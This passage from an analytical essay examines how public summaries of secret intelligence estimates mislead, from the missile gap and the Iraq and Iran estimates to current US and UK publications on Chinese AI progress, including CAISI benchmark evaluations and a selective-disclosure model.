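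In a 1986 interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric*, Gilpatric said the disclosure was meant for Moscow, which was then pressing the Western powers over access to Berlin, and for the NATO allies, who needed reassurance. Private messages could not have fully served either purpose. Khrushchev had used his imaginary missiles to frighten people well beyond Washington, and his threats kept some of their force as long as those people believed in the missiles, whatever American officials knew.

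### Did the speech push Khrushchev towards Cuba?

Seven months later Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the world came close to war in October 1962. The historian Michael Beschloss and others have argued that Gilpatric's speech helped to provoke him. The speech came during a Communist Party congress in Moscow, so it humiliated Khrushchev in front of his party and the foreign delegates. It also exposed a bluff he had relied on for years, and he needed a cheap replacement. According to the September estimate, the Soviets had few ICBMs but 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. From Cuba these missiles could reach the United States. The plan called for 40 launchers there, which would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based launchers able to hit American cities.

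The argument depends on separating the effect of the speech from the effect of the weakness it exposed, and I doubt that anyone can do this cleanly. Khrushchev would have known how few ICBMs he had without Gilpatric's speech, and he could read Alsop's column too. His position was also getting worse regardless of publicity, because American factories were producing missiles quickly while the Soviet programme had stalled. A later American estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, attributes the interruption in Soviet ICBM construction mainly to technical trouble with the two new models.

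Khrushchev had other motives. He said afterwards that he wanted to protect Cuba, which a CIA-trained force had tried to invade at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. Gilpatric did not think the Cuban missiles changed the strategic balance much. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he called them an important tactical step that would have complicated American dealings with NATO and over Berlin.

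The strongest evidence for a direct reaction comes from the days after the speech. Khrushchev's defence minister answered Gilpatric angrily at the congress, and on 30 October the Soviets exploded the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. But Khrushchev had announced that test before Gilpatric spoke. The speech probably made a bad position more embarrassing, and may have made a quick remedy more attractive. A stronger claim would require a Soviet document that ties the decision to put missiles in Cuba to the speech and not just to the missile balance.

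### Soviet Military Power

Twenty years later the Pentagon began regularly publishing estimates of Soviet forces. Caspar Weinberger, President Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, released the first edition of *Soviet Military Power* in the autumn of 1981. It grew out of a secret briefing for NATO ministers. Weinberger wanted Americans to support a much larger defence budget and Europeans to support new nuclear missiles in Europe. The Pentagon published new editions nearly every year until the Soviet Union collapsed, and it now publishes similar reports on China.

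The glossy booklets relied heavily on artists' paintings, which could show a new submarine or a test site without revealing how sharp American satellite photographs were. But the paintings gave readers no evidence they could check. One picture in the first edition laid the outline of a Soviet tank factory over the Mall in Washington to show how large it was. As the missile analysts had learned, a factory's size does not show how many weapons it produces or whether crews can use them.

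Much of the series was accurate. The submarines, bombers and mobile missiles it described mostly existed or soon would. The Pentagon said that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted it. The Pentagon also said that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk came from a military laboratory. Moscow blamed bad meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin conceded that the military was responsible.

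The Pentagon also presented possibilities as threats, suggesting that lasers at the Sary Shagan test site could be used against American satellites. When American scientists and members of Congress visited the site in July 1989, they found lasers far too weak for that. Reviewers complained most that the first edition had almost nothing on American or allied forces, so readers could not tell whether a given number of Soviet tanks was frightening. The Soviet government replied in 1982 with its own illustrated booklet, which did the same in reverse. The Pentagon also said little about the Soviet economy. In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, but Weinberger's booklets kept describing a relentless build-up.

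Later disclosures from Moscow indicated that at least one Western estimate had been too low. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at about 45,000 nuclear warheads, thousands more than American analysts had thought. Critics who assumed that the Pentagon exaggerated everything would have been wrong about the size of the nuclear stockpile. Readers would have done better to trust the series on whether a weapon existed, but much less on how well it worked or what it was for.

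### Is China's AI another missile gap?

In autumn 2026 *Foreign Policy* published an essay that compares the American view of Chinese AI to the missile gap. According to a Russian-language account by Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, the essay says that the Air Force looked at Soviet factories and predicted 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and that Washington reasons similarly when it says China will reach human-level AI first unless American laboratories redouble their efforts. This history is somewhat inaccurate, because in February 1960 the Air Force forecast 35 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of that year. In 1957, US intelligence agencies had defined a "substantial" programme as 500 ICBMs.

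The essayist argues that Washington is measuring the wrong thing. It watches the quality of frontier models, while Beijing cares about getting AI into factories and selling Chinese standards abroad, and has set a target of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The essayist doesn't claim that Chinese models are worse than they appear, and cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the best of them a few months behind the American ones. The analogy is better than it first looks, because American politicians in 1960 argued about ICBMs while the Soviets were building hundreds of medium-range launchers pointed at Europe. The 1961 estimate concluded that Soviet planners wanted more of these launchers than the agencies had thought.

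The analogy works less well as a warning against exaggeration, though, because the evidence about the two rivals is so different. The obvious modern equivalent of counting factories is counting compute. 80,000 Hours estimates in *China's AI runs on American chips* that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Judging by compute alone would therefore make China look weaker than it is, whereas judging by factories in 1960 made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was. In both cases, analysts knew more about the inputs than about the decisions that turned them into weapons or models.

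Most leading Chinese laboratories also release open-weight models, which American engineers can download and test. They had no such access to the Soviet SS-6 missile in 1960. A large error about released models is therefore unlikely to last four years, but this testing does not help correct errors about models that a laboratory keeps to itself, which are the ones a secret estimate would cover.

Once analysts have the model, they still need a unit. A launcher is a fairly good one, though the agencies' numbers weren't very useful until they stopped counting all missiles and counted only those on launchers. AI progress has too many possible units. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, puts the lag at two to three months. Stanford's AI Index, as relayed by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in *من سبوتنيك إلى ديب سيك* ("From Sputnik to DeepSeek"),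 puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 2.7 percent in March 2026. The think tank CNAS, in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), notes that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place on a well-known leaderboard for one kind of programming within a day of its release in July.

Different estimates of China's lag in AI can all be true. Suppose the best American model scores 60 on a test, the best Chinese model scores 51, and American scores have been rising by 1.5 points a month. China is six months behind. If American scores had been rising by three points a month, the same gap would be a three-month lag. On another test, the Chinese model might score higher. A politician can therefore pick a true number to alarm people or to calm them, whereas in 1961 a photograph of an empty field was hard to dispute.

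AI development also moves faster. According to the September 1961 estimate, a launch site took about 18 months or more to build, so a photograph of one gave over a year's warning. A rival laboratory could train and release a model in less time than the agencies normally take to write a National Intelligence Estimate. A mistaken estimate might be corrected sooner for the same reason, but the policies based on it would not necessarily change. Kennedy sped up American missile production in the spring of 1961, before the revised estimate, and the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs after the government knew that the missile gap had been imaginary.

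The missile gap most closely resembles the AI race in its politics. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, recall that the Senate's Democratic leader was repeating the phrase "Sputnik moment" within days of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing a model in January 2025. Transformer, in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, documents how AI companies have used fear of China to argue for military contracts and lighter regulation, much as the Air Force used fear of Soviet missiles. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that commentators who say China is catching up often mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for capabilities. CIA analysts made both mistakes in 1959, when they believed Khrushchev's boast and then estimated what his factories could produce.

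Qian also asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The analysts of 1960 at least knew they were trying to calculate how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases in one salvo, though they gave up because small changes in their assumptions changed the result too much. Nobody has yet said what a rival could do with a six-month lead in AI that it could not do with a three-month one, so if a government published either figure, readers would have to guess how worried to be.

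## How do public summaries of secret estimates mislead?

Voters in 1960 heard about the missile gap mainly through leaks and campaign speeches. In October 2002, by contrast, the American intelligence agencies wrote the public version of an estimate themselves. They had just finished a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the CIA published an unclassified "white paper" on the same subject a week before Congress voted on the use of force. American-led forces invaded in March 2003 and found none of the stockpiles the agencies had described.

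### Two versions of the Iraq estimate

Anyone can now compare the two texts, because the White House released the estimate's key judgments in July 2003. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence made its own comparison in its July 2004 report on prewar intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee concluded that the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to a public that could not see the original. These are three of the judgments:

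| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Analysts had "little specific information" on the stockpile. Saddam Hussein probably had at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500. | Saddam probably had "a few hundred metric tons". |
| Biological weapons | "We judge" that Iraq has some agents and could quickly make more, for delivery by bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives. | Iraq has some agents and could quickly make more, for delivery by the same means, "including potentially against the US Homeland". |
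| Drones | Iraq is developing a drone probably intended to deliver biological agents. The Air Force's intelligence director disagrees and thinks its main role is reconnaissance. | "Most analysts believe" the drone is probably intended to deliver biological agents. |

Cutting "we judge" probably did less harm than the other changes. A box at the end of the classified key judgments listed Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons under "high confidence", so the analysts were nearly as sure as the white paper made them sound. Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they had removed the word "we" for style, since the paper would represent the whole government.

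The chemical weapons figure is more misleading. Readers of the classified sentence would have known that 100 to 500 tons was close to a guess, but the public summary's "a few hundred metric tons" sounds like a rough count.

The agencies had also admitted, near the top of the estimate, that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. The key judgments of the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) omitted this admission and stated flatly that Baghdad was hiding large parts of the programmes. Later, the paper did include a version of the admission, but it blamed Iraqi concealment and described the missing information as "yet to be uncovered", which assumes there was something to uncover.

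The phrase "most analysts" did the most to obscure dissent, because it suggests that only a few individuals disagreed, when whole agencies did, including some that knew the subject best. The white paper named none of these agencies. Among them, the Air Force had the main responsibility for technical analysis of drones. The Department of Energy employed the government's experts on centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably not for centrifuges, although it agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear programme, and it declined to predict when Iraq might get a bomb.

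For members of Congress deciding about a war, the most relevant omission concerned what Saddam would do with his weapons. The analysts had low confidence in their predictions about this. Their best judgment was that he was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being, because exposure would give Washington a stronger reason to attack him, but that he would probably attempt them if he feared his regime was about to fall. By the agencies' own account, an invasion would therefore make an attack on American soil more likely. The white paper's writers left this out and added the phrase about the homeland. A committee aide told reporters that neither George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, nor the official who had overseen the estimate could explain who had put the phrase in.

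Nearly all the caveats and dissents removed from the public version had made Iraq look less threatening or the agencies less certain. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said the changes all made Iraq look more dangerous, which is a slight overstatement. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) lists several alarming claims that were also removed, including a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents and a claim that it had made much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. Some of these may have been cut to protect sources.

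The order in which officials wrote the documents explains part of this. In May 2002, the National Security Council staff asked for a public paper, and Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* points to a draft from July. Senators did not ask for the classified estimate until September. Officials then merged the existing paper with declassified parts of the estimate. Some of the merged paper was therefore older than the estimate and had been written to make a public case, but readers took it for a summary of the agencies' most careful work.

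A public summary that kept every caveat in the classified estimate on Iraq would have told people accurately what the agencies believed, but it would still have misled them because the agencies were wrong. The Senate committee also found, as Kerr (2004) reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, that the estimate's main judgments overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. Readers of a government paper on a rival's AI have to allow for the possibility that the paper misrepresents the classified estimate and that the estimate itself is wrong, and they cannot detect either error from the text alone.

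### One reporter and one passage

By the summer of 2003, American troops had searched Iraq for months without finding the weapons. On 6 July Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, wrote in *The New York Times* about a trip he had made to Niger for the CIA in 2002 to investigate a report that Iraq was buying uranium there. He had come back doubting the report, and he accused the administration of twisting the intelligence. Officials in Vice President Dick Cheney's office took this as an attack on Cheney's credibility.

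Two days later Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis "Scooter" Libby, met Judith Miller, a reporter for the same newspaper, at a Washington hotel and discussed the Iraq estimate with her, though it was still officially classified. Aftergood (2006), in *Bush Authorized Disclosure of NIE to NY Times' Miller*, takes this account from a court filing by the prosecutors who later charged Libby with lying to investigators. Libby had objected that he could not discuss a classified document. Cheney then told him that President George W. Bush had authorised it, and Cheney's lawyer advised that the president's authorisation amounted to declassification. Libby testified that he could not remember another case like it. As far as he knew, nobody at the other agencies had any part in the decision.

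By his own account, Libby was to tell Miller that the estimate's key judgments included the claim that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium. The phrase actually comes from page 24, outside the key judgments. On the same page, the analysts wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had obtained any. Sixty pages later, in an annex, the State Department's intelligence bureau called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious". So the passage chosen to answer Wilson was a minor one, and the bureau had already raised much the same doubt as he had.

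At the hotel meeting, Miller heard a one-sided version from an official who wanted to win an argument. Ten days later, on 18 July, the White House formally released the key judgments and a few other excerpts. These included both the uranium passage and the State Department's dissent, so any reader could compare the two.

The disclosure was probably lawful, because the president has the power to declassify. As TIME reported in *When Is a Leak Not a Leak*, Democrats called it a leak and the White House called it a factual rebuttal that served the public interest. A lawyer familiar with the case told the magazine that Bush had ordered the material released and left the method to Cheney. But declassification normally makes information available to everyone. Here a single reporter got it, and most of the government's classification officials would still have had to treat it as secret.

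The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents, requested the estimate under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2004 the CIA sent back a copy with nearly everything blacked out. The National Security Archive (2006) found that, apart from title pages and a list of officials, every readable passage had already been released in July 2003. The CIA may have been too cautious, but the contrast with the July release suggests that what reached the public depended largely on whether it was useful to somebody in office.

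### Iran: an accurate summary that people misread

The agencies changed their methods after Iraq. They required collection agencies to formally review their own sources, explained in print what their terms for probability and confidence meant, and displayed dissents prominently. The best-known product of these reforms was the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear work. It ran to 140 pages, with 1,500 source notes, and the agencies delayed it by months to check new information that might have been Iranian disinformation.

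On 3 December 2007, US intelligence agencies published the key judgments of the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007) with almost no changes from the classified text. In the first sentence, the analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in the autumn of 2003. They added in the same sentence, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons.

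A footnote to the first half of that sentence defined "nuclear weapons program" as the design and construction of a weapon and any secret work on converting and enriching uranium. The definition excluded Iran's declared civil work on conversion and enrichment.

The exclusion mattered because a bomb needs both a working design and enough highly enriched uranium, and the uranium usually takes longer to get. Centrifuges that make fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb if they run for longer. Iran had resumed enrichment in January 2006 and was installing centrifuges at Natanz, where inspectors could see them. The UN Security Council had demanded that it stop and had imposed sanctions when it did not. The work Iran had halted was mostly the part it could most easily finish later.

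The agencies' forecast of when Iran might have a bomb had barely moved. In 2005 they thought Iran was unlikely to make a weapon before the early to mid-2010s. In 2007 they thought it would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, though the State Department's bureau thought 2013 was the earliest likely date. But the 2005 analysts had been highly confident that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons", so newspapers led with the change in that judgment.

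On 24 October the Director of National Intelligence, Michael McConnell, issued guidance that the key judgments of intelligence estimates should stay classified. He reasoned that analysts who expected publication might adopt "less bold approaches" or change how they described events (Aftergood 2007, *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates*). On 27 November the heads of the agencies approved the Iran estimate and decided not to release it, but Bush overruled them that weekend.

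*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton 2013), a case study commissioned by the CIA, gives the reasons for Bush's change of mind. The United States had spent years using its intelligence to persuade other countries that Iran wanted a bomb, so it arguably owed them the new conclusion. Cheney said that everything leaked anyway. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, worried that members of Congress would compare the new conclusion with the earlier judgments, which were already public, and accuse the White House of hiding the difference.

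The Iraq white paper also constrained Hadley. He thought the analysts would have written the key judgments very differently for the public, but he could not rewrite them because Congress would have compared the public text with the classified one and accused the administration of manipulation. So the administration published, with almost no preparation, a text written for officials who already knew that enrichment was the main problem.

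At the press briefings, reporters asked why the government had been wrong for two years and why the president had exaggerated the threat. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared a "great victory". Bush wrote later that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. The estimate had credited international pressure with stopping the weapons work, and publishing that finding seems to have reduced the pressure. Bush had a motive to blame the estimate for his diplomatic difficulties, though, and Russia and China had never been keen on sanctions. The release probably made another round of sanctions harder to pass and may have weakened it, but the Security Council did adopt one in March 2008.

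The Heritage Foundation's *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* accused the analysts of burying an "extremely narrow definition" in a footnote. "Burying" is unfair, since the footnote was on the first page of the key judgments and the second half of the opening sentence also contained a warning. But the criticism is partly right, because most people take a nuclear weapons programme to mean everything that brings a country closer to a bomb, and few newspaper readers ever see a footnote. Treverton thinks the analysts should have opened with a clear statement of what the estimate did not cover. He explains that they put the halt first because new rules told them to draw attention to changed judgments. Expert readers need to know what has changed, but members of the public, who never knew the old judgment in any detail, need to know how worried to be.

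Treverton also notes that the central finding held up. Senior intelligence officials repeated it until at least early 2012. The analysts had been careful and, as far as anyone can tell, correct, but many readers concluded that Iran had given up its route to a bomb.

This seems to both support and undercut McConnell's guidance. The text was frank partly because its authors expected it to stay secret, as he had hoped, but the same expectation left it without the explanation that outsiders needed. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who advised the CIA on declassification, sided with McConnell because he thought an author who expected publication would find it hard not to wonder how each sentence would look in *The New York Times*. Michael Tanji, who had worked on several estimates, replied that public opinion was never a consideration. Both argued only from experience and common sense. In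 the Iraq case, at least, officials writing for the public produced a bolder text than the analysts had written in secret, the opposite of what McConnell feared.

### How to mislead with defensible statements

These cases show five ways a public summary can mislead, and each would also work with an assessment of AI. They could be applied, for example, to the earlier hypothetical judgment that by next June Laboratory X will very likely have a model that does as well on a fixed set of programming tasks as the best American model now on sale.

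| Device | Where it appeared | What it could do to a release about Laboratory X |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped caveats | Iraq's chemical stockpile | "Laboratory X will match the best American model by next June." |
| Omitted dissent | Iraq's drones and nuclear programme | "Most analysts expect Laboratory X to catch up", although the agency that knows most about chips does not. |
| Narrow definition | Iran's "nuclear weapons program" | "Laboratory X has stopped training frontier models", where "training" covers only the first stage and leaves out the later stages that improve a model's skills. |
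| Timing | The Iraq white paper, a week before the vote | Officials publish the judgment just before a vote on chip exports, when outsiders have no time to examine it. |
| Choice of excerpt | The uranium passage given to Miller | Officials publish the one test on which Laboratory X is close and withhold the four on which it trails badly. |

A summary can mislead without anyone intending it. The Iran analysts chose their definition for sound technical reasons, and the officials who cut "we judge" may well have thought they were tidying the prose. Besides the likelihood, the first example in the table drops the programming tasks and the words "now on sale", so a claim about one skill and a product that everyone can buy becomes a claim that Laboratory X has caught up altogether.

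Outsiders can check a published definition and object to a summary's timing when it is released, but they cannot spot a dropped caveat or an omitted dissent until the original comes out. For Iraq, that took nine months, by which time the invasion had already happened. With AI, officials may be most tempted to choose excerpts selectively, because the public measures of progress already conflict.

### What should a reader infer from silence?

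Economists have a reason to expect that selective disclosure will not work for long. If a seller can prove a product's quality at negligible cost, it has a strong incentive to do so, because buyers will hold its silence against it. Hotz and Xiao, who study what firms tell their customers, trace this idea to two 1981 papers, one by Paul Milgrom and the other Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

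Suppose every seller of a used car has an inspector's report with a score from 1 to 10, all scores are equally common, and buyers know this. Sellers can show or withhold the report, but they cannot forge it. If every seller withheld it, buyers would assume an average score of 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or better would do better to show theirs. Buyers would then infer that the remaining sellers had scores from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs. The average among the rest would fall to 2, and sellers with a 3 would show theirs. This continues until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing the report, and buyers can infer their score from their silence.

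By this reasoning a government that published only alarming findings about Laboratory X would fool nobody. Readers would assume that whatever it held back was reassuring. But the argument depends on buyers knowing that the report exists. Change the example so that half the sellers never had an inspection, and buyers cannot tell who they are. A seller with a bad report can now pass for a seller with none. The sellers with scores from 1 to 4 stay silent for good, and the best a buyer can do is to value any silent seller's car at about 4.6.[^]

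Intelligence is much closer to the second version. The public does not know how many findings an agency has, or on which subjects. Unlike the car seller, officials may also withhold a finding simply to protect its source. Outsiders usually cannot verify what officials do publish. Buyers know every seller wants a high price, but a government may want the public alarmed about a rival's AI one month and calm about it the next.

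Many readers of a public summary will not notice that it leaves something out. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a single firm selling to two kinds of customer, those who know that a product might have a harmful side effect and those who have never thought about it. The larger the second group, the less likely the firm is to disclose. Most newspaper readers resemble the second group when it comes to secret estimates.

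### Ten findings, four published

An invented example shows how much readers' conclusions can differ. The agencies want to know whether Laboratory X is "close" (within six months of the best American laboratory) or "far" (further behind). Before seeing any evidence, everyone considers the two equally likely. The agencies collect ten independent findings. If the laboratory is close, each finding has a 60 percent chance of being alarming and a 40 percent chance of being reassuring. If it is far, the chances are reversed.

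Each alarming finding therefore multiplies the odds that the laboratory is close by 60/40, or 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. The agencies have four alarming findings and six reassuring ones, so the odds are 1.5⁴ ÷ 1.5⁶, or about 0.44 to 1. An analyst who has seen all ten findings would put the probability that Laboratory X is close at 31 percent and conclude that it is probably far behind.

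The government publishes only the four alarming findings. A trusting reader treats them as a fair sample, as if officials had withheld the others for reasons unrelated to their content. This reader puts the odds that Laboratory X is close at 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 84 percent. Although every published finding is true, that estimate is 53 percentage points too high. If the government had wanted calm, it could have published only the six reassuring findings and brought the same reader's estimate down to 8 percent.

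A wary reader assumes that the government published every alarming finding and withheld every reassuring one. What this reader should believe depends on how many findings there were:

| Findings held in total | Reassuring findings withheld | Probability that Laboratory X is close |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 84% |
| 6 | 2 | 69% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 31% |
| 12 | 8 | 16% |

If the wary reader knows that the total was ten, they can infer the withheld findings and arrive at the analyst's 31 percent. This is the case Grossman and Milgrom had in mind. But the reader does not know the total. Suppose the five totals in the table seem equally likely beforehand. Four alarming findings would suggest that the laboratory is close if the total is small, and far if the total is large. Weighing each possibility by how well it fits the four published findings, the reader arrives at 49 percent, almost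 exactly the starting estimate.

So the wary reader avoids being fooled but learns almost nothing from four true findings. In practice, findings are also rarely independent. If all four came from the same informant, even the trusting reader should treat them as closer to one finding, which would justify only 60 percent. Readers can't check this when a release conceals its sources.

Suspicion also hurts honest governments. Suppose the agencies had only four findings, all alarming, and published every one. The evidence would then justify 84 percent, but the release would look the same as before, so the wary reader would stay at 49 percent. French and German officials, who remembered Iraq, were in roughly the wary reader's position in early 2022. Stating the total number of findings would close the gap, but only for readers who believed that total.

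## What do governments already publish about foreign AI?

Nobody outside government knows how many findings on foreign AI the intelligence agencies hold, but the published record has grown quickly. By December 2026 the United States had published an annual intelligence survey, a Pentagon report, testimony on Chinese chip output and at least five sets of tests of Chinese models, one of them jointly with Britain.

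US intelligence agencies do not appear to have published a National Intelligence Estimate on foreign AI, or any comparable joint estimate with key judgments, confidence levels and recorded dissents. A classified one may well exist. The official claims available to the public come from documents that officials wrote for release from the start.

### Two short claims about China

The closest thing to a public estimate is the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified survey that U.S. intelligence agencies send to Congress each spring. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026), the agencies called China the "most capable competitor" in AI in the March 2026 edition and wrote that Beijing wants to replace the United States as the leader by 2030.

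Neither claim is very informative. "Most capable competitor" ranks China above America's other rivals, but it would be equally true whether the best Chinese models were two months or two years behind. The 2030 goal was already public, because the Chinese government published a plan in 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by then. The agencies also stated China's rank as fact, with no likelihood or confidence level. ODNI presents its *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) as the collective insights of all the agencies, and the format has no equivalent of the footnotes in which an agency can dissent from a National Intelligence Estimate.

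The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, a successor of sorts to *Soviet Military Power*, came out just before Christmas 2025. Times News Global's *Pentagon Report Warns China Closing Gap in AI Military Capabilities* quotes the main passage on AI, in which officials wrote that Chinese progress on language models in 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American ones. That information was a year old when the report came out. The passage also doesn't give the size of the gap or how it was measured, so the Chinese laboratories could have gone from twelve months behind to ten, or from twelve to three. The officials didn't hedge this claim, but elsewhere they hedged a much safer one, that China "almost certainly" sees the need to control the story people hear during a war.

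### Counting chips

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House hearing that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. He also warned Americans against a false sense of security, saying that China was catching up quickly.

Kessler's number is an upper limit, like the 1960 forecasts of how many missiles a Soviet factory could produce. He gave no lower figure, probability or source. It is also unclear whether he was counting pieces of silicon or packages. Huawei's most advanced Ascend chip at the time joined two pieces in one package, so counting pieces would give a total up to twice as high. Both halves of his statement also suited his department, because low output suggests that export controls work and a rival that is catching up is a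 reason to keep them. The number may still be right, but outsiders cannot test it.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000, reports on similar questions. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission found that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, still trail Nvidia, and that China had not solved its problems making logic chips, memory chips and the machines that produce them. It also judged that China still had far less computing power available, mainly because of American export restrictions, although Chinese companies had used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Because of this remote access, counting Chinese-made chips is a poor way to estimate how much compute Chinese laboratories can use.

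### Testing the models themselves

The best-documented official claims come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does no intelligence work. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI cited this instruction that September when it released its first evaluation, which found that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones. CAISI (2025) then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models.

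In May 2026 CAISI published a lag in months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and described its method in enough detail for outsiders to follow. CAISI (2026) ran the model on its own cloud servers and tested it on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scored answers, in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

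CAISI combined the scores with item response theory, a technique from school exams. It estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together from one table of right and wrong answers, since only good students tend to answer hard questions correctly. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50 percent when the two are equal. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of the five fields, and rescaled the capability estimates so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten.

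DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. CAISI plotted the scores against release dates and drew a trend line through each country's leading models. The American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the model, released on 16 June by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at the time. It found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber tasks. CAISI printed margins of error for every score and set the company's own claims beside its findings. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found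 that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built itself and Z.ai could not have trained on. This is the closest any of these publications comes to recording a dissent. Anyone with enough computing power can look into the disagreement by downloading GLM-5.2 and rerunning the public tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had written only about American systems until July 2026, when it joined CAISI in testing another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes what the model could do without estimating its lag in months. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt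 out of ten. In a second test, models had to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

The institutes called this work preliminary. They said their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 had a wide margin of error because it rested on a single benchmark, and that the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. The Kimi K3 assessment therefore gives readers a much clearer idea of what to doubt than the Annual Threat Assessment does.

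### Choosing what to publish

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw how DeepSeek V4 did on them, which protects against officials picking the tests that suit them. Nothing comparable governs which evaluations the Commerce Department publishes, or when. A former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, so publishing the results promptly would have told people a good deal. He had left the government when he wrote this and was arguing for more testing, but his account fits the gap between R1's release and CAISI's first publication in September.

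CAISI later published its reports faster. Its report on DeepSeek V4 came out within weeks of the model's release in April, and its report on Kimi K3 within seven days. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, three weeks after the model's release, but it includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the real delay was probably a month or more.

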